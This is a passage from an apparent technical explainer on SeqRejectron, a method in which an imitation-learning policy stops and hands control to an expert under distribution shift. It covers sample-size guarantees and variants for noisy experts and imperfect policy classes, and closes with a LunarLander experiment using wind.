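Rejectron's greedy search does not extend directly to trajectories, because each new rival might move the stopping point forward by just one step. The number of rounds could therefore grow with H.

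### The guarantee and the sample size

With n trajectories from each environment, SeqRejectron's stopping rate in training and its excess cost in the test environment (as a share of the maximum possible cost) are both of order √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and other logarithmic factors are ignored. Reducing both to order ε therefore takes order log|Π|/ε² trajectories from each environment, the same dependence on ε as in PQ-learning.

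With about 22,000 policies, 100,000 trajectories of each kind and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits early stops to 4.4% of training runs and the excess cost to about 18% of the maximum, ignoring a small computational error. These limits do not depend on the number of steps, but the maximum cost may grow with the length of the task, and log|Π| also grows with it if the learner chooses a separate rule for each step.

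If the expert sometimes acts at random, two policies can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. In this case, SeqRejectron adds up a measure of the difference between each validator and the base policy, and stops when the total for any validator passes a threshold θ. The general guarantee for this version requires order 1/ε⁵ labelled trajectories, compared with the lower bound of order 1/ε³ described earlier. There is no known way to run it efficiently with a standard ERM oracle.

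A version with a penalty like Rejectron's Λ handles the case where no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If the best policy deviates from the expert at least once in at most a fraction Δ of runs in each environment, both bounds approach order √Δ as the data grow. This resembles the √η loss for imperfect classes in PQ-learning, but Δ counts every run with a deviation at any step, so small errors at each step can make it large.

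### A test with a simulated lunar lander

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on LunarLander, a simulation in which a policy steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The training environment had no wind and a weak initial push, while the test environment had wind blowing to the right and a stronger push. Each of 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled trajectories. When the learner stopped, the expert took over.

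As θ rose, the share of runs in which the learner handed over fell quickly to nearly zero in training, but much more slowly in the test environment. At θ = 2, the learner rarely stopped in training and still detected the wind reliably. Adding validators made it hand over more often, mainly in the test environment, but the effect soon levelled off.

The experiment sampled policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations and picked the three that differed most from the base policy on the test trajectories. It did not use the game that the theorem relies on. How to choose θ in practice remains open, because the learner never observes costs in the test environment.
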